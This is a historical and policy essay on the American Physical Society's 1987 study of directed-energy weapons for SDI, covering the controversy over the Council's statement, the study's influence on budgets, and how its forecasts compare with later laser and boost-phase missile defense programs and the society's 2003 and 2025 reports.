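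The critics did get a hearing. *Physics Today* published the ten-point debate in November, four months after the report appeared in *Reviews of Modern Physics*, and a further paper by Canavan and Seitz was due to appear in *Nature*. Canavan said that it had been hard to find a proper forum, and thanked the society and the magazine for providing one. But the July supplement printed the 424-page report without any objections. The society could easily have included a short reply in the same volume, which would have removed Teller's grounds for complaint.

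### The Council's statement of 24 April

The Council adopted the report on 21 April. On 24 April, the day after the report's release, it adopted its own statement on SDI. According to Orear and Havens (1986), in January 1986 Council member Michael Fisher had introduced a motion prepared by the Cornell physicist Jay Orear. The Council decided instead to have a special committee examine whether a statement was desirable and, if so, draft one. Val Fitch, the society's president in 1987, later said that the Council had discussed the subject at every meeting for more than two years and had always decided to wait for the study.

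The statement begins with four of the study's findings. The Council then wrote that it had "a public responsibility to express concerns" that went beyond beam weapons. It listed three concerns and ended with two recommendations. The Council described the statement as separate from the study and broader in scope.

| The Council's claim | What the study provided |
|---|---|
| Beam weapons need far better performance than anyone has achieved, and an informed decision about them is a decade or more away | Full support; these are the group's own findings |
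| Even a very small share of nuclear weapons getting through would cause unprecedented death and suffering | None; the group did not estimate casualties |
| An effective defense is likely to be decades away, "if ever" | Partial support; the group covered beam weapons and did not review kinetic-energy weapons |
| Building prototypes or deploying components too early risks enormous waste | Partial support; the group warned against premature demonstrations of beam weapons but estimated no costs |
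| SDI should not be a controlling factor in security planning or arms control | Only the size of the technical gap; the group left out policy and arms control |
| There should be no early commitment to deploying SDI components | Indirect support; the group did not review the weapons proposed for early deployment |

The claim about casualties needed no study, since even Carter's "near-perfect" defense would have let through 100 megatons.

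The last recommendation was the politically important one. In January, Physics Today had reported that Senator Dan Quayle, Representative Jack Kemp and other conservatives had written to Reagan to complain that another ten years of feasibility studies was "not politically sustainable". They wanted the early, mostly ground-based defenses that Teller also supported. The Council was responding to a real proposal, though one that did not depend on lasers or particle beams.

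The Council should have known this, because Pake's letter had mentioned SDIO's shift toward kinetic-energy weapons. According to Physics Today's *Postscript* (1987), Pake wrote that SDIO's short-term plans now largely limited beam weapons to telling warheads from decoys. Four days later the Council advised against early deployment anyway. Wood and Canavan said the Council had done so "on the basis of no technical studies or reviews done by it".

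Here the critics were mostly right, although the study was more relevant than they acknowledged. Most of the threats to satellites that the group described could also destroy satellites that carried rockets, so a physicist could reasonably infer that an early system with satellites would be vulnerable. But that inference has little bearing on the mostly ground-based system that Quayle and Kemp proposed.

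The critics also made the statement sound harsher than it was. Seitz called it a dismissal of all efforts at an American missile defense, and Wood and Canavan said it condemned every prospect of near-term deployment. The Council had advised against an *early* commitment but had not opposed research.

### The authors object

SDIO complained that the statement "clearly exceeds" the scope of the study and that at least several members of the study group had not been consulted about it. The Council had no duty to consult them, since the statement was its own. But the first half of the page consisted of the study group's findings, under the society's name, and a hurried reader could easily have attributed the rest to the group too.

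In an open letter to Fitch that Avizonis and colleagues published in October, 14 of the study's 17 authors objected that the Council had explicitly joined its views to a selected summary of their findings. The Council had said that its concerns went beyond the study, but they thought this did not remove the risk of confusion. They did not want to appear in statements "on matters neither we nor they studied".

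The signers included both co-chairs, Avizonis, and skeptics such as Marshall and Yariv, so the letter was not a defense of SDI. Salpeter, Sessler and Hebel did not sign, for reasons not given in the letter. The signers complained partly about layout and partly about evidence, and the Council could have fixed the layout by using a second sheet of paper.

### Whether a society should speak

Seitz opposed such statements in general. He thought scientific societies serve science and the country best when they do all they can to avoid political positions on national issues, and that scientists have other ways to express political views. He considered the technical chapters an honest but flawed attempt. He found the summary more pessimistic than the chapters, and the Council's statement, more pessimistic still, "twice removed from the technical facts". He concluded that the Council had made a political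 as well as a scientific declaration.

Cranberg was right that the Council went beyond the study, and the Council had said so openly. The disagreement is over whether it should have. Physicists know more than other citizens about lasers, but no more about how much risk the country should accept in dealing with the Soviet Union. Cranberg could have accepted every number in the report and still rejected the Council's advice. He argued that the two possible errors were unequal. If he was wrong about SDI, the country would merely fail to reach a goal, but if the skeptics were wrong and the Soviets built an effective defense first, he expected the result to be slavery. The Council's recommendation about arms control also depends on a judgment about which risks to accept, and a technical study of beam brightness could not settle that.

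The case for taking a position is that silence would not have kept the society out of politics. In its press release, SDIO said it was pleased the society had "responded to the President's challenge" to seek defenses against missiles, and presented the report as an invitation to physicists to help solve the remaining problems. DeLauer had supported the study in 1983 partly because he hoped it would rally scientists behind the president's aims. If the society had published only the technical findings, the program's officials could have presented them as a contribution to SDI. The Council therefore had some reason to make clear that the report did not endorse the program.

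It also had a precedent in the Council's earlier statement on nuclear arms control. A defense of that statement in Physics Today (1983) explained that the Panel on Public Affairs screened resolutions on public issues related to physics before the Council acted on them. Wood and Canavan nevertheless claimed that only a vote of the full membership could commit the society on basic policy. Without citing any clause, they added that the society's charter and tax exemption kept it out of policy debates, so the Council "may well have contravened" both.

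Whatever the charter allowed, it is still fair to ask who authorized the statement. In a September letter to Physics Today (1983), a reader who disagreed with an engineering society's support for two nominees to the Environmental Protection Agency argued that an organization should poll its members and record the result before taking a political stand, or else name the people who wrote the position. The American Mathematical Society did hold a vote on SDI. According to Shulman, in *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military*, 57 percent of those voting approved a resolution that the society would not support the program and that people representing the society could not seek SDI money.

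A vote of the members shows everyone how large the minority is. Judging by the 1986 poll, the physicists' Council would probably have won one, with about a third of the members opposed. The Council attributed its judgment to itself, but the headline on the press release called it an "APS statement", and a newspaper reader would not have known the difference. A vote would also have added nothing to the technical case, since most members had studied kinetic-energy weapons no more than the Council had.

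### What the statement did to the report

Richard Wilson of Harvard thought that the Council had damaged the directed-energy report by making a political statement too soon. He said that an early statement "tends to downgrade the report itself", and he thought that the Council should have waited six months. Wilson had chaired the society's 1985 study of radioactive releases from severe reactor accidents. When he presented it to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, the chairman asked him four times whether to change the rules for emergency planning. Each time Wilson answered that the group had not considered the matter in detail, but that individual members would gladly give their own opinions the next day. For the next six months he kept quiet about any views on nuclear power that were not in the reactor report, and he believed that it was widely read as a result.

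Fitch partly agreed. He conceded that it might have been better not to restate the study's conclusions, and that the timing may have made the report easier to discredit. He attributed the timing to the Council meeting infrequently and happening to meet just after the Pentagon cleared the report. The Council had met in January 1986 and planned to meet again that April, so waiting Wilson's six months would have meant letting about two meetings pass.

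The statement had little effect on the public. Fitch had seen only one reference to it in the press, by Flora Lewis in The New York Times in July, while the study received extensive coverage. Wilson, who disapproved of the statement, said that several of his contacts in Washington had paid attention to the study and ignored the Council.

The political attacks would have come anyway. Holmes published his first critique on the day the Council acted, and it did not mention the statement. He called the study "basically good physics" but thought it went beyond physics in doubting that the satellites would survive, and that it did not seriously analyze the Soviet threat or countermeasures. The second criticism was unfair, because the report has a chapter on each subject. In early May the columnist William Rusher suggested that the society was a mouthpiece for leftist propaganda. Gwynne (1987),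 in *Physicists Question SDI Weapons*, observed that people almost inevitably give a political meaning to every action connected with such a report. He thought the technical findings alone cast doubt on the recent decisions to move quickly toward deploying simple defenses.

The statement of 24 April let critics point to a political act by the body that had commissioned the study and appointed the reviewers. Until then, they could accuse the reviewers only of holding private opinions. Wood and Canavan said the statement raised questions about the Council's objectivity in setting up and supervising the whole project. Seitz argued that the society was drifting away from the facts and presented the statement as the last step. The Heritage Foundation repeated his conclusion two days after the briefing.

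The argument is weak, because the Council issued its statement after the authors had finished, and several of them did not know about it beforehand. But it was easy to understand, unlike a dispute over the size of a laser spot, and the Council's statement had made it possible.

Members of Congress were pressing for early deployment that spring, and both houses were set on cutting SDI's budget request by $2 billion or more. If the Council had waited six months, until October, its statement might have come too late to influence either decision. Leaving out the four findings would have had no drawback. The Council could then have given its own reasons for opposing early deployment, and the study group would have had much less to object to.

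## What the study changed, and how its forecast has held up

Congress cut the administration's request for SDI in 1987, and some observers gave the physicists part of the credit. In an opinion article that year, *The SDI 'Quick Fix' Is Fading Fast*, Scribner wrote that the program had suffered "several staggering body blows" and gave the study as his first example. William Havens, the society's executive secretary, had said in April that the study might be the society's most important ever, and Val Fitch told readers of The Wall Street Journal that it would make an important contribution to policy. Both men spoke for the society, though, and did so before they knew what Congress would do.

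### The budget before and after

Congress settled the 1987 budget in the fall of 1986, while officials were still checking the report for secrets. It settled the 1988 budget about seven months after the report's release. The 1987 figures come from Scribner, who expected $3.9 billion or less for 1988. *'Star Wars' May Harm Economy, Research Group Says*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported in November that House and Senate negotiators had agreed on $3.9 billion.

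| Fiscal year | Request | Congress allowed | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987, before the report | $4.8 billion | $3.5 billion | 27 percent |
| 1988, after the report | $5.4 billion (Scribner) or $5.7 billion (Los Angeles Times) | $3.9 billion | 28 or 32 percent |

Congress had therefore cut SDI almost as deeply before anyone outside the government could read the report. If lawmakers had repeated the 27 percent cut, the program would have received between $40 million and $260 million more than it did, depending on which figure for the request is right. This difference is only a rough guide to the study's effect, because Congress might have been more generous the second time without the study. SDI's budget still grew by 11 percent, and the final cut was smaller than the cuts of $2 billion or more that both houses had wanted in June.

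Lawmakers also had reasons to cut SDI that did not depend on laser power. Scribner mentioned their anger at the administration's new reading of the ABM Treaty, which would have allowed more testing in space. A 1985 law required Congress to reduce the federal deficit. The Council for Economic Priorities, a private research group, argued that SDI was crowding out civilian science and wanted it cut to about $2 billion. The group told the Los Angeles Times that the Pentagon's share of federal research money had risen from 50 percent in 1980 to 73 percent.

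### What Congress did with the report

Members of Congress mostly argued about the report. On 6 May Representative Henry Hyde sent his colleagues a letter headed "Falsehood flies on falcon's wings / While truth shuffles along in wooden shoes" that called the study "egregiously flawed". He relied on the National Review column about the satellites' power needs.

Seitz, Wood and Canavan spoke on 19 May to the House Republican Research Committee, a party organization with no authority over the budget. Physics Today described the audience as "a scattering" of Republican members, along with the press. It also reported that some people in Washington thought the criticism would inevitably lead to hearings on directed-energy weapons.

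The House Armed Services Committee, which helps set the military budget, was still discussing one of the report's assumptions five months after publication. According to Canavan's account in Canavan and colleagues, SDIO sided with him about the billion-watt laser at the committee's September hearing. He doesn't connect the hearing to the budget that Congress settled in November.

The study had a clearer effect on the debate among specialists. The society had asked the group for a technical reference that would improve public discussion, and people on both sides used it as one. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization complained about the summary but said it would measure its progress against the report and thought the report would help attract technical talent. Canavan took many of his numbers and equations from the report, and the November debate would have been much harder to follow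 if each side had started from its own secret data. SDIO's view also reached the society's members through the July issue of Physics and Society (1987), a newsletter of one of the society's divisions, which carried news of the study's release and two articles on SDI's progress, one by SDIO's Louis Marquet.

The historian Benjamin Wilson noted in the American Institute of Physics' *Light and Shadow* (2018), the summary of a talk, that most of the group's members worked or consulted for organizations that SDI funded. He presented this as a strain on a study that was supposed to be completely independent. It also meant that people from the program's own contractors and laboratories had helped write the unwelcome conclusions, so SDIO might have found the report harder to dismiss than one by outsiders.

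### What would probably have happened anyway

The most important change in SDI, the shift to kinetic-energy weapons, came too early for the report to have caused it. SDIO had the draft from September 1986, so the physicists' findings may have encouraged the shift. But the conservatives who pressed for early deployment favored rockets simply because they would be ready sooner. By November 1987 Canavan himself was writing that all directed-energy weapons played "a backup role" to kinetic ones.

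Kinetic-energy weapons remained the leading approach. Lowell Wood, who had told the Republicans that the physicists were too pessimistic about lasers, became the chief promoter of Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for thousands of small homing interceptors in orbit. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush reduced the goal of SDI from stopping a massive Soviet attack to stopping a limited one, and the Soviet Union broke up at the end of that year. The Clinton administration renamed the SDI organization in 1993 and concentrated on defenses against shorter-range missiles.

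Nobody can separate the study's effect on SDI from these events. The report may have helped lawmakers who already wanted to spend less, and it probably made officials more careful in their claims about beam weapons. The budget figures are consistent with such an effect but don't establish it.

### The forecast and its rivals

The physicists' forecast is easier to check because it included dates. They expected no substantial use of beam weapons before 2000 and a decade or more of research before an informed decision. Wood and Canavan, by contrast, hoped for an effective defense of some kind within a decade, and SDIO aimed for a development decision in the 1990s.

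American missile defense had no beam weapon in 2000 and still had none in 2007. That year the Defense Science Board (2007), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, reported that years of investment had not produced a single operational high-energy laser for any purpose. The physicists were right about 2000, but a "not before" forecast is easy to get right, since theirs would have been just as correct if the first weapon had appeared in 2001 or never.

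Later forecasters who were less cautious than the physicists did worse. In June 2001 the same board listed laser programs that it expected to produce fielded weapons within five to twenty years. That December MacRae (2001) wrote in *The Promise and Problems of Laser Weapons* that the armed services would "probably field a whole family of operational lasers" over the next 20 years. Six years later the board reviewed its list. The Pentagon had ended the Army's laser for shooting down rockets, whose progress had been one reason for the 2001 study, and had "effectively abandoned" the orbital laser meant to destroy missiles. Engineers had postponed the main test of the Airborne Laser, an anti-missile laser carried in a Boeing 747, by almost a year for every year that passed.

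### Weapon by weapon

| Weapon | What the group said missile defense needed | Later high point | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical laser in orbit | About 20 megawatts | About 1 megawatt, on the ground and in an aircraft | About 20 |
| Free-electron laser on the ground | At least 1 gigawatt on average | About 14 kilowatts, at the Jefferson Laboratory in Virginia in 2006 | About 70,000 |
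| Neutral particle beam | A few hundred million volts | 1 million volts in space, in a 1989 rocket flight | A few hundred |
| X-ray laser | Unknown | No further tests after the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992 | Unknown |

SDIO was most clearly overconfident about the particle beam. It had called the step from 5 million volts to weapon energies "a modest extrapolation". The rocket experiment showed that an accelerator could work in space, but the United States never flew one anywhere near the required energy. In 2019 the Pentagon planned to test a particle beam in orbit by 2023 but shelved the idea within months.

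The chemical laser is more interesting because in 1987 a reasonable person could have expected it to succeed. Kumar Patel got 200 watts of continuous power from a carbon dioxide laser in the mid-1960s, according to a history of early laser weapons by Optica, the optics society. By 1987 the best chemical laser had passed 1 megawatt. Although these were different kinds of laser, the increase was 5,000-fold in about 22 years, or 47 percent a year. At that rate, engineers would have closed the remaining 20-fold gap and reached 20 megawatts by about 1995.

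Chemical laser power stopped increasing instead. In 2007 the Defense Science Board still described the strongest chemical lasers as "megawatt-class". They were so large and needed so much fuel that they could fit only in an aircraft the size of a 747 or at a fixed ground site. Bloembergen and Patel had anticipated part of this problem when they warned about the design of the record-setting laser.

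One type of chemical laser, the atomic iodine laser, improved about 200-fold, from 5 kilowatts in 1987 to about a megawatt in the Airborne Laser. It still needed to improve by another factor of about 500 to close the group's 100,000-fold gap.

### The Airborne Laser

On 11 February 2010, off the coast of California, the Airborne Laser became the first beam weapon to destroy a ballistic missile whose engines were still burning. The physicists had analyzed this task 23 years earlier, including how bright the beam would have to be at a useful distance. The Airborne Laser's beam was not bright enough at such a distance.

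Defense Secretary Robert Gates told a House committee in May 2009 that the laser would have to be 20 to 30 times more powerful to be fired from far enough away. Without that increase, the aircraft would have had to circle inside Iran's borders to hit an Iranian missile. The low end of his range happens to match the physicists' corrected gap of 20 for chemical lasers, but their figure was for a satellite with a much bigger mirror. Gates had already canceled plans for a second aircraft. The Pentagon ended the program in late 2011, after about 16 years and $5 billion.

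Gates's judgment is probably the closest thing to the "informed decision" that the group had in mind. He had a full-sized weapon to look at and estimates of what a fleet would cost. He decided 22 years after the report, so "a decade or more" was correct but optimistic. For lasers in orbit, nobody ever built enough hardware to make a decision based on comparable evidence.

### Today's military lasers

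Military lasers have since become useful at a different job. *Directed-Energy Weapons* (Ellis, 2015), a study for the Center for a New American Security, describes Navy tests in which a ship's laser shot down a drone in 2013 and attacked small boats in November 2014. These electric lasers use solid crystals or optical fibers, need no chemical fuel, and are much weaker than the earlier chemical lasers.

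| Laser | Power | Year | How far below 20 megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy's LaWS, on the USS Ponce | 30 kilowatts | Deployed 2014 | 670 times |
| US Navy's HELIOS, for the destroyer USS Preble | 60 kilowatts | Delivered 2022 | 330 times |
| Israel's Iron Beam | 100 kilowatts | Delivered 2025 | 200 times |
| Lockheed Martin's laser for the Pentagon | 300 kilowatts | Delivered 2022 | 67 times |

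Power alone makes these lasers look better than they would be against distant missiles, because brightness also depends on the mirror. Suppose that the 300-kilowatt laser has a wavelength of one micrometer and a mirror half a meter wide. Its brightness is then

300,000 W × (0.5 m)² / (0.000001 m)² = 7.5 × 10¹⁶ watts per steradian,

about 3,600 times less than the 2.7 × 10²⁰ of the 20-megawatt chemical laser with its 10-meter mirror.

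A laser like this can still destroy a drone because the drone is so close. At 2 kilometers instead of 2,000, a beam of the same brightness is a million times as intense, which more than makes up for the factor of 3,600, even after losses from the air and an unsteady aim. Drones are also slower and flimsier than missiles. Success against them is therefore almost no evidence that a laser in orbit could destroy a missile, which is easy to miss when officials call both "laser defense". Paul Scharre, who wrote the preface to Ellis's study, thought the small lasers were nearly ready for use but still called missile-killing lasers "a distant prospect".

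### Beam weapons in Golden Dome

The United States has returned to the idea of a national missile defense with weapons in space. President Donald Trump ordered the program now called Golden Dome on 27 January 2025. His order called for interceptors in orbit that could destroy missiles in the boost phase. It also called for "non-kinetic" weapons, a category that includes lasers and electronic jamming, to supplement the interceptors.

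Congress's funding followed the same priorities. The budget law of July 2025 provided $5.6 billion for space-based and boost-phase interceptors, about 22 times the $250 million it provided for developing and testing directed-energy weapons. In 1983 many people expected lasers and particle beams to be the main part of a missile defense. They have a secondary role in the current one, roughly the role SDIO had given them by 1987.

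### Did the programs fail for lack of money?

A supporter of beam weapons could object that none of this tests the forecast. The physicists assumed intensive research and "the best of circumstances", and conditions after 1991 were far from that. If the country had kept spending as it did in the 1980s, engineers might have had their answer sooner.

Funding certainly shrank. Ellis calculated that the Pentagon spent about $405 million on directed-energy weapons in 2014, only 36 percent of its 2007 spending after adjusting for inflation. He wanted it to spend two to three times as much on lasers and five to ten times as much on microwave weapons, and noted that even this would restore the total to only about half its level at the end of the Cold War. By that reckoning, spending at the end of the Cold War was at least four times the 2014 level.

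The Airborne Laser counts against this argument because it was well funded. According to the Defense Science Board, it was taking more than half of the Pentagon's directed-energy spending and was still years late. In the end, its problem was too little power at long range, as the physicists had described. The board gave several reasons for the slow progress of lasers in general, including unexpected technical difficulties, a lack of priority and too many scattered projects. It also asked for much more money for solid-state lasers, so it did think funding mattered.

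The board also suggested why directed energy had lost its funding. The field suffered from "a history of overly optimistic expectations", and commanders had learned to trust ordinary weapons instead. In the early 1970s the Air Force canceled a short-range missile partly because it expected fighter aircraft to carry lasers soon, but more than 30 years later fighters still had none. Lasers lost funding partly because their technical problems had kept disappointing the people who paid for them.

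SDI spent about $30 billion in its first decade, on all kinds of weapons and sensors, and ended it without a beam weapon that anyone could seriously propose to deploy. This is evidence against the view that the physicists were too pessimistic, and against Wood and Canavan's hope of an effective defense within ten years. It doesn't show that another decade at the same level of spending would also have failed. The group's date for deployment has held up, but its estimate of how long intensive research would take was never properly tested, because the intensive research stopped first.

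## The physicists' later studies of missile defense

The 1987 study set aside kinetic-energy weapons, which the United States later relied on for its national missile defense. The American Physical Society returned to missile defense twice. In July 2003 it released a long study of how to intercept missiles in the boost phase. It released a shorter report on defense against North Korean missiles in February 2022, soon withdrew it, and reissued it in February 2025. Neither group saw classified information, so neither report needed official approval.

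### An open study

Barton, Falcone and colleagues (2004) based the *Report of the American Physical Society Study Group on Boost-Phase Intercept Systems* only on the open literature and their own calculations. Daniel Kleppner of MIT and Frederick Lamb, an astrophysicist at the University of Illinois, co-chaired the group of twelve. As in 1987, the members came from universities, weapons laboratories and outside firms, and six senior scientists reviewed the text in place of a journal's referees. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations, which had helped fund the directed-energy study, funded this one with the W. Alton Jones Foundation and the society.

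The society had learned from the quarrel over its 1987 statement. It told its boost-intercept study group to take "no position with regard to the wisdom of deployment", according to Physics Today's *Boost Intercept Study Completed* (2003). After more than two and a half years of work, the group produced six conclusions and 17 findings but no recommendations.

### The time available

The study's central calculation is the time available to hit a missile before it is fast enough to reach American territory. A typical intercontinental missile burns for about four minutes if its fuel is liquid and three if it is solid. Even with better satellites than the country then had, the defender would need 45 to 65 seconds to detect the launch and work out roughly where the missile was going. The missile might also reach the necessary speed up to 40 seconds before its engines would normally stop. The group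 concluded that an interceptor would have less than 170 seconds to reach a liquid-fuel missile and less than 120 seconds to reach a solid-fuel one. In most cases it would have to travel at least 500 kilometers.

A simple formula gives a feel for the problem. Suppose that an interceptor accelerates steadily for 50 seconds and then coasts at its top speed. It goes as far as if it had flown at top speed for 25 seconds less:

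distance ≈ top speed × (flight time − 25 seconds).

| Interceptor's top speed | Against a liquid-fuel missile (170 seconds) | Against a solid-fuel missile (120 seconds) | Against a solid-fuel missile, after 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km/s | 725 km | 475 km | 325 km |
| 6.5 km/s | 940 km | 620 km | 420 km |
| 10 km/s | 1,450 km | 950 km | 650 km |

These distances overstate an interceptor's reach, because the formula leaves out gravity and air resistance and uses the longest possible flight times. Even with these favorable assumptions, a 5-kilometer-per-second interceptor, about the fastest that a Navy cruiser could carry, lacks the range to stop solid-fuel missiles. If officials take half a minute to confirm that the launch is an attack, only the fastest interceptor in the table can still reach 500 kilometers.

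In the group's own, more detailed simulations, the United States would need interceptors with a speed of 6.5 kilometers per second in Russia or the Sea of Japan to protect all 50 states from liquid-fuel missiles launched from North Korea. It would have to fire them within about 40 seconds of working out the missile's course. Against solid-fuel missiles, it would need interceptors with a speed of about 10 kilometers per second, which nobody had built. They would be half again as fast as the missile and would have to reach that speed in a quarter of the time. Most of the interceptions would take place over China, which might mistake the interceptors for an attack. Iran is larger, so interceptors would have to start farther from the missile's path. The group thought that defending the whole country against solid-fuel missiles from Iran was impractical.

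The study group found no fundamental obstacle to hitting an accelerating missile if the interceptor got close enough. But the final homing stage would have to weigh 90 to 140 kilograms, substantially more than others had assumed, which would make the whole rocket bigger. A hit might also leave the warhead intact, so that it fell short of its target, perhaps on Canada or another American city.

Interceptors in orbit would avoid the problem of geography, but most of them would be on the wrong side of the Earth at any moment. The group estimated that the country would need at least 1,600 to be sure of reaching a single solid-fuel missile. At about 1,200 kilograms each, they would weigh

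1,600 × 1.2 tonnes ≈ 1,900 tonnes,

which the group gave as at least 2,000. The United States would have had to launch five to ten times as much into space each year as it did then.

### The critics of 2004

Michael Levi of the Brookings Institution raised the most careful objections in *Boost-Phase Missile Defense Debate Continues* (2004). He praised the study as the most thorough public examination of the subject but thought it overstated its case. The group had assumed that the defender must know the missile's course fairly precisely before firing. Levi pointed out that the defender could instead fire several interceptors as soon as it detected the launch, each aimed at a different possible course. He thought this might save 15 to 20 seconds, enough for an interceptor flying at 6.5 kilometers per second to travel another 100 to 130 kilometers.

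This would be a real gain, but the defender would use more interceptors and fire them before anyone knew where the missile was headed. The group had already warned that a boost-phase defense might have to shoot at every large rocket that nobody had cleared in advance, including those carrying satellites. Levi's method would make that problem worse.

He also complained, as Seitz had in 1987, that the conclusions were more pessimistic than the chapters. The body of the study said that the 10-kilometer-per-second interceptor could stop solid-fuel missiles from North Korea with about 30 seconds to spare, but the group's magazine article called such a defense infeasible. The difference is mostly about whether anyone could build and operate that interceptor. Levi conceded that a revised study might be no more favorable, because some of the group's assumptions were optimistic. One of them, described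 in Physics Today's *Boost-Phase Defense Against Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles*, was that the attacker would have only early-1960s missile technology.

In the same exchange, Dean Wilkening thought more highly of interceptors fired from aircraft than Kleppner, Lamb and Mosher (2004) did. They replied that his figures assumed an airborne radar that did not exist and would probably take the Pentagon more than ten years to field.

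The programs that the group examined did not last. The Pentagon canceled the Kinetic Energy Interceptor, a ground-based rocket meant to reach 6 to 8 kilometers per second, in 2009, according to SpaceNews, and the Airborne Laser ended in 2011. *Physicists Argue US ICBM Defenses are Unreliable* (Thomas, 2022) quotes Lamb's later view that the 2003 study had helped to draw skeptical attention to boost-phase systems. The study may have had that effect, since it challenged many of the assumptions behind the Bush administration's $600 million boost-phase program, according to Physics Today's *APS Study Points to Severe Limits on Boost-Phase Missile Defense* (2003), but the first cancellation came six years after the study.

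### A report issued twice

The next report had a narrower purpose. The Pentagon had proposed adding layers to its existing defense, and the society's Panel on Public Affairs wanted a short, readable assessment of the whole system. Lamb chaired the group, with Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists and James Wells of the University of Michigan as co-chairs. Other members included Philip Coyle, a former chief weapons tester at the Pentagon, and scientists from Los Alamos and Livermore. The group asked whether current or proposed systems could stop one North Korean missile, or ten fired in quick succession, within the next 15 years. It did not consider Russian or Chinese missiles.

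The American Physical Society released the first version of the report in February 2022 and had taken it off its website by September. In a statement that month, the society explained that nine independent experts had reviewed the text and the Council had approved it, but that the section on the boost phase contained two technical errors (American Physical Society, 2022). The society had also told key staff in Congress and the executive branch. It regretted that its first notice on the website had not specifically mentioned the errors, and it recruited another expert to check the revision.

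The New York Times' *Physics Body Concedes Mistakes in Study of Missile Defense* (2022) reported that the errors "downplayed the effectiveness of a novel plan for shooting down missiles". This was probably a plan that the physicists Richard Garwin and Theodore Postol had advocated, in which drones off the North Korean coast would fire the interceptors. The correction mattered because such errors would make missile defense look harder than it was, as critics had accused the society of doing in 1987.

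The revised text of *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (Lamb, Grego and colleagues, 2025) examines at length the plan to shoot down North Korean missiles from drones while the missiles' engines are still burning. North Korea's main liquid-fuel missile, the Hwasong-15, burns for 289 seconds, longer than the missiles in the 2003 study. The defender could fire 65 seconds after launch and would have to hit the missile by about 260 seconds to protect the whole country, which leaves the interceptor about 195 seconds to reach it. The study found a strip of sea from which drones carrying 5-kilometer-per-second interceptors could protect the entire continental United States, if North Korean air defenses reached only 100 kilometers offshore and the defender fired without pausing. If the air defenses reached 200 kilometers, the strip would almost disappear. The study judged that the United States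 could develop and deploy such a system within 15 years.

They also examined a more specific proposal, to use rockets that burned out in 25 seconds instead of 50. By the simple formula, the shorter burn would add about 60 kilometers to the reach of a 5-kilometer-per-second interceptor. They calculated a gain of only about 15 kilometers, because the rocket would lose more speed to the air. The interceptor would also coast longer without being able to steer.

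While the society was revising the report, the drone plan lost much of its value. In April 2023 North Korea tested the Hwasong-18, a solid-fuel missile that burns for about 170 seconds. The defender would have only about 100 seconds between firing an interceptor and the last useful moment to hit the missile. The report found no safe position from which even the faster interceptor could protect the East Coast against a launch from the north of the country. The 2003 group had expected that North Korea might have long-range missiles within 10 to 15 years and had urged planners to take solid fuel seriously. North Korea first tested a long-range missile in 2017, within that period, and a solid-fuel version about five years after the period ended.

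### The 44 interceptors

The only system now defending the continental United States against long-range missiles is the Ground-based Midcourse Defense, with 40 interceptors in Alaska and four in California. It tries to hit warheads as they coast through space. In 20 tests since 1999, it had destroyed the target 11 times. Lamb and colleagues argued that even this record was too favorable, because the Pentagon had scripted the tests. Only two used targets with the range of an intercontinental missile, and none involved several missiles at once.

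To make up for poor reliability, the defender would fire four or five interceptors at each object that might be a warhead. Ten missiles with no decoys at all would therefore use up at least 40 of the 44. Suppose that each interceptor works as often in war as in the tests and that the failures are independent. The chance of stopping all ten warheads with four interceptors each is

(1 − 0.45⁴)¹⁰ ≈ 0.66,

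so at least one would get through about a third of the time. Both assumptions are generous. Interceptors that share a design flaw, or that all chase the same decoy, will fail together. And if each missile released just one decoy that the defense could not recognize, the defender would need 80 interceptors.

The Pentagon's testing office concluded that the system had shown it could defend against "a small number of ballistic missile threats employing simple countermeasures". Lamb and colleagues accepted that it might have some capability against the simplest threats. The two sides disagree about whether North Korea would use only simple decoys. Lamb and colleagues cited a 1999 intelligence assessment that new missile powers would probably have countermeasures by the time they tested their missiles.

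### Interceptors in orbit

The authors updated the 2003 estimates for a defense in space, using the same method.

| Attack | Interceptors needed if firing is almost automatic | Interceptors needed with 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) | 400 | 500 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

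Defending against solid-fuel missiles takes four times as many interceptors because there is less time to reach them. An interceptor in orbit has about 220 seconds to reach the liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 and 120 to reach the solid-fuel Hwasong-18, and it loses about 20 seconds of each while it accelerates. It can therefore reach only half as far against the solid-fuel missile and covers a quarter of the area. The figures are minimums because they allow for no interceptor failures and leave Alaska and the northern cities undefended.

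The authors put the initial cost of the 5,500-interceptor system at $100 billion to $180 billion, or $10 billion to $18 billion for each attacking missile. They thought North Korea could add a missile for about $20 million. They described the defender's cost disadvantage as a factor of 1,000, though their figures give 500 to 900.

Launch prices are the weakest part of this estimate, because they date from 2012 and rockets have since become much cheaper. The physicists acknowledged that costs could fall by a factor of ten or more. SpaceX planned to build and launch its Starlink communications satellites for about $3 million a tonne. At that price the 3,300 tonnes of interceptors would cost about $10 billion, or $1 billion for each attacking missile, and the defender would still spend 50 times as much as the attacker. A supporter of space weapons could reasonably reply that the United States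 is much more than 50 times as rich as North Korea, but that argument doesn't work against China.

### The report and Golden Dome

The society reissued the report just after President Trump ordered the program that became Golden Dome. According to *Dome of Delusion* (Moric, 2025), the program aims to stop ballistic, hypersonic and advanced cruise missiles from both major and small powers, and Trump announced an initial $25 billion for it in May 2025. The physicists had studied a much easier problem, so their figures are a lower limit for Golden Dome.

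Opponents of the program took up the report. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* cited its finding on the existing interceptors, and Wells, who co-chaired the study, presented the results that May at a Vienna seminar described in VCDNP's *Strategic Missile Defence* (2025). The Union already had a connection to the study through Grego, who works there. Congress was evidently not persuaded, because that July it funded the kinds of interceptors the physicists were most pessimistic about.

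Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022) reported that officials at the Missile Defense Agency, the successor to SDIO, had contested the findings and referred to the latest annual report of the Pentagon's testing office. An agency spokesperson told the outlet that recent tests had succeeded in "operationally realistic scenarios". But the physicists also relied on the testing office, and noted that it had consistently rated the realism of the tests as low.

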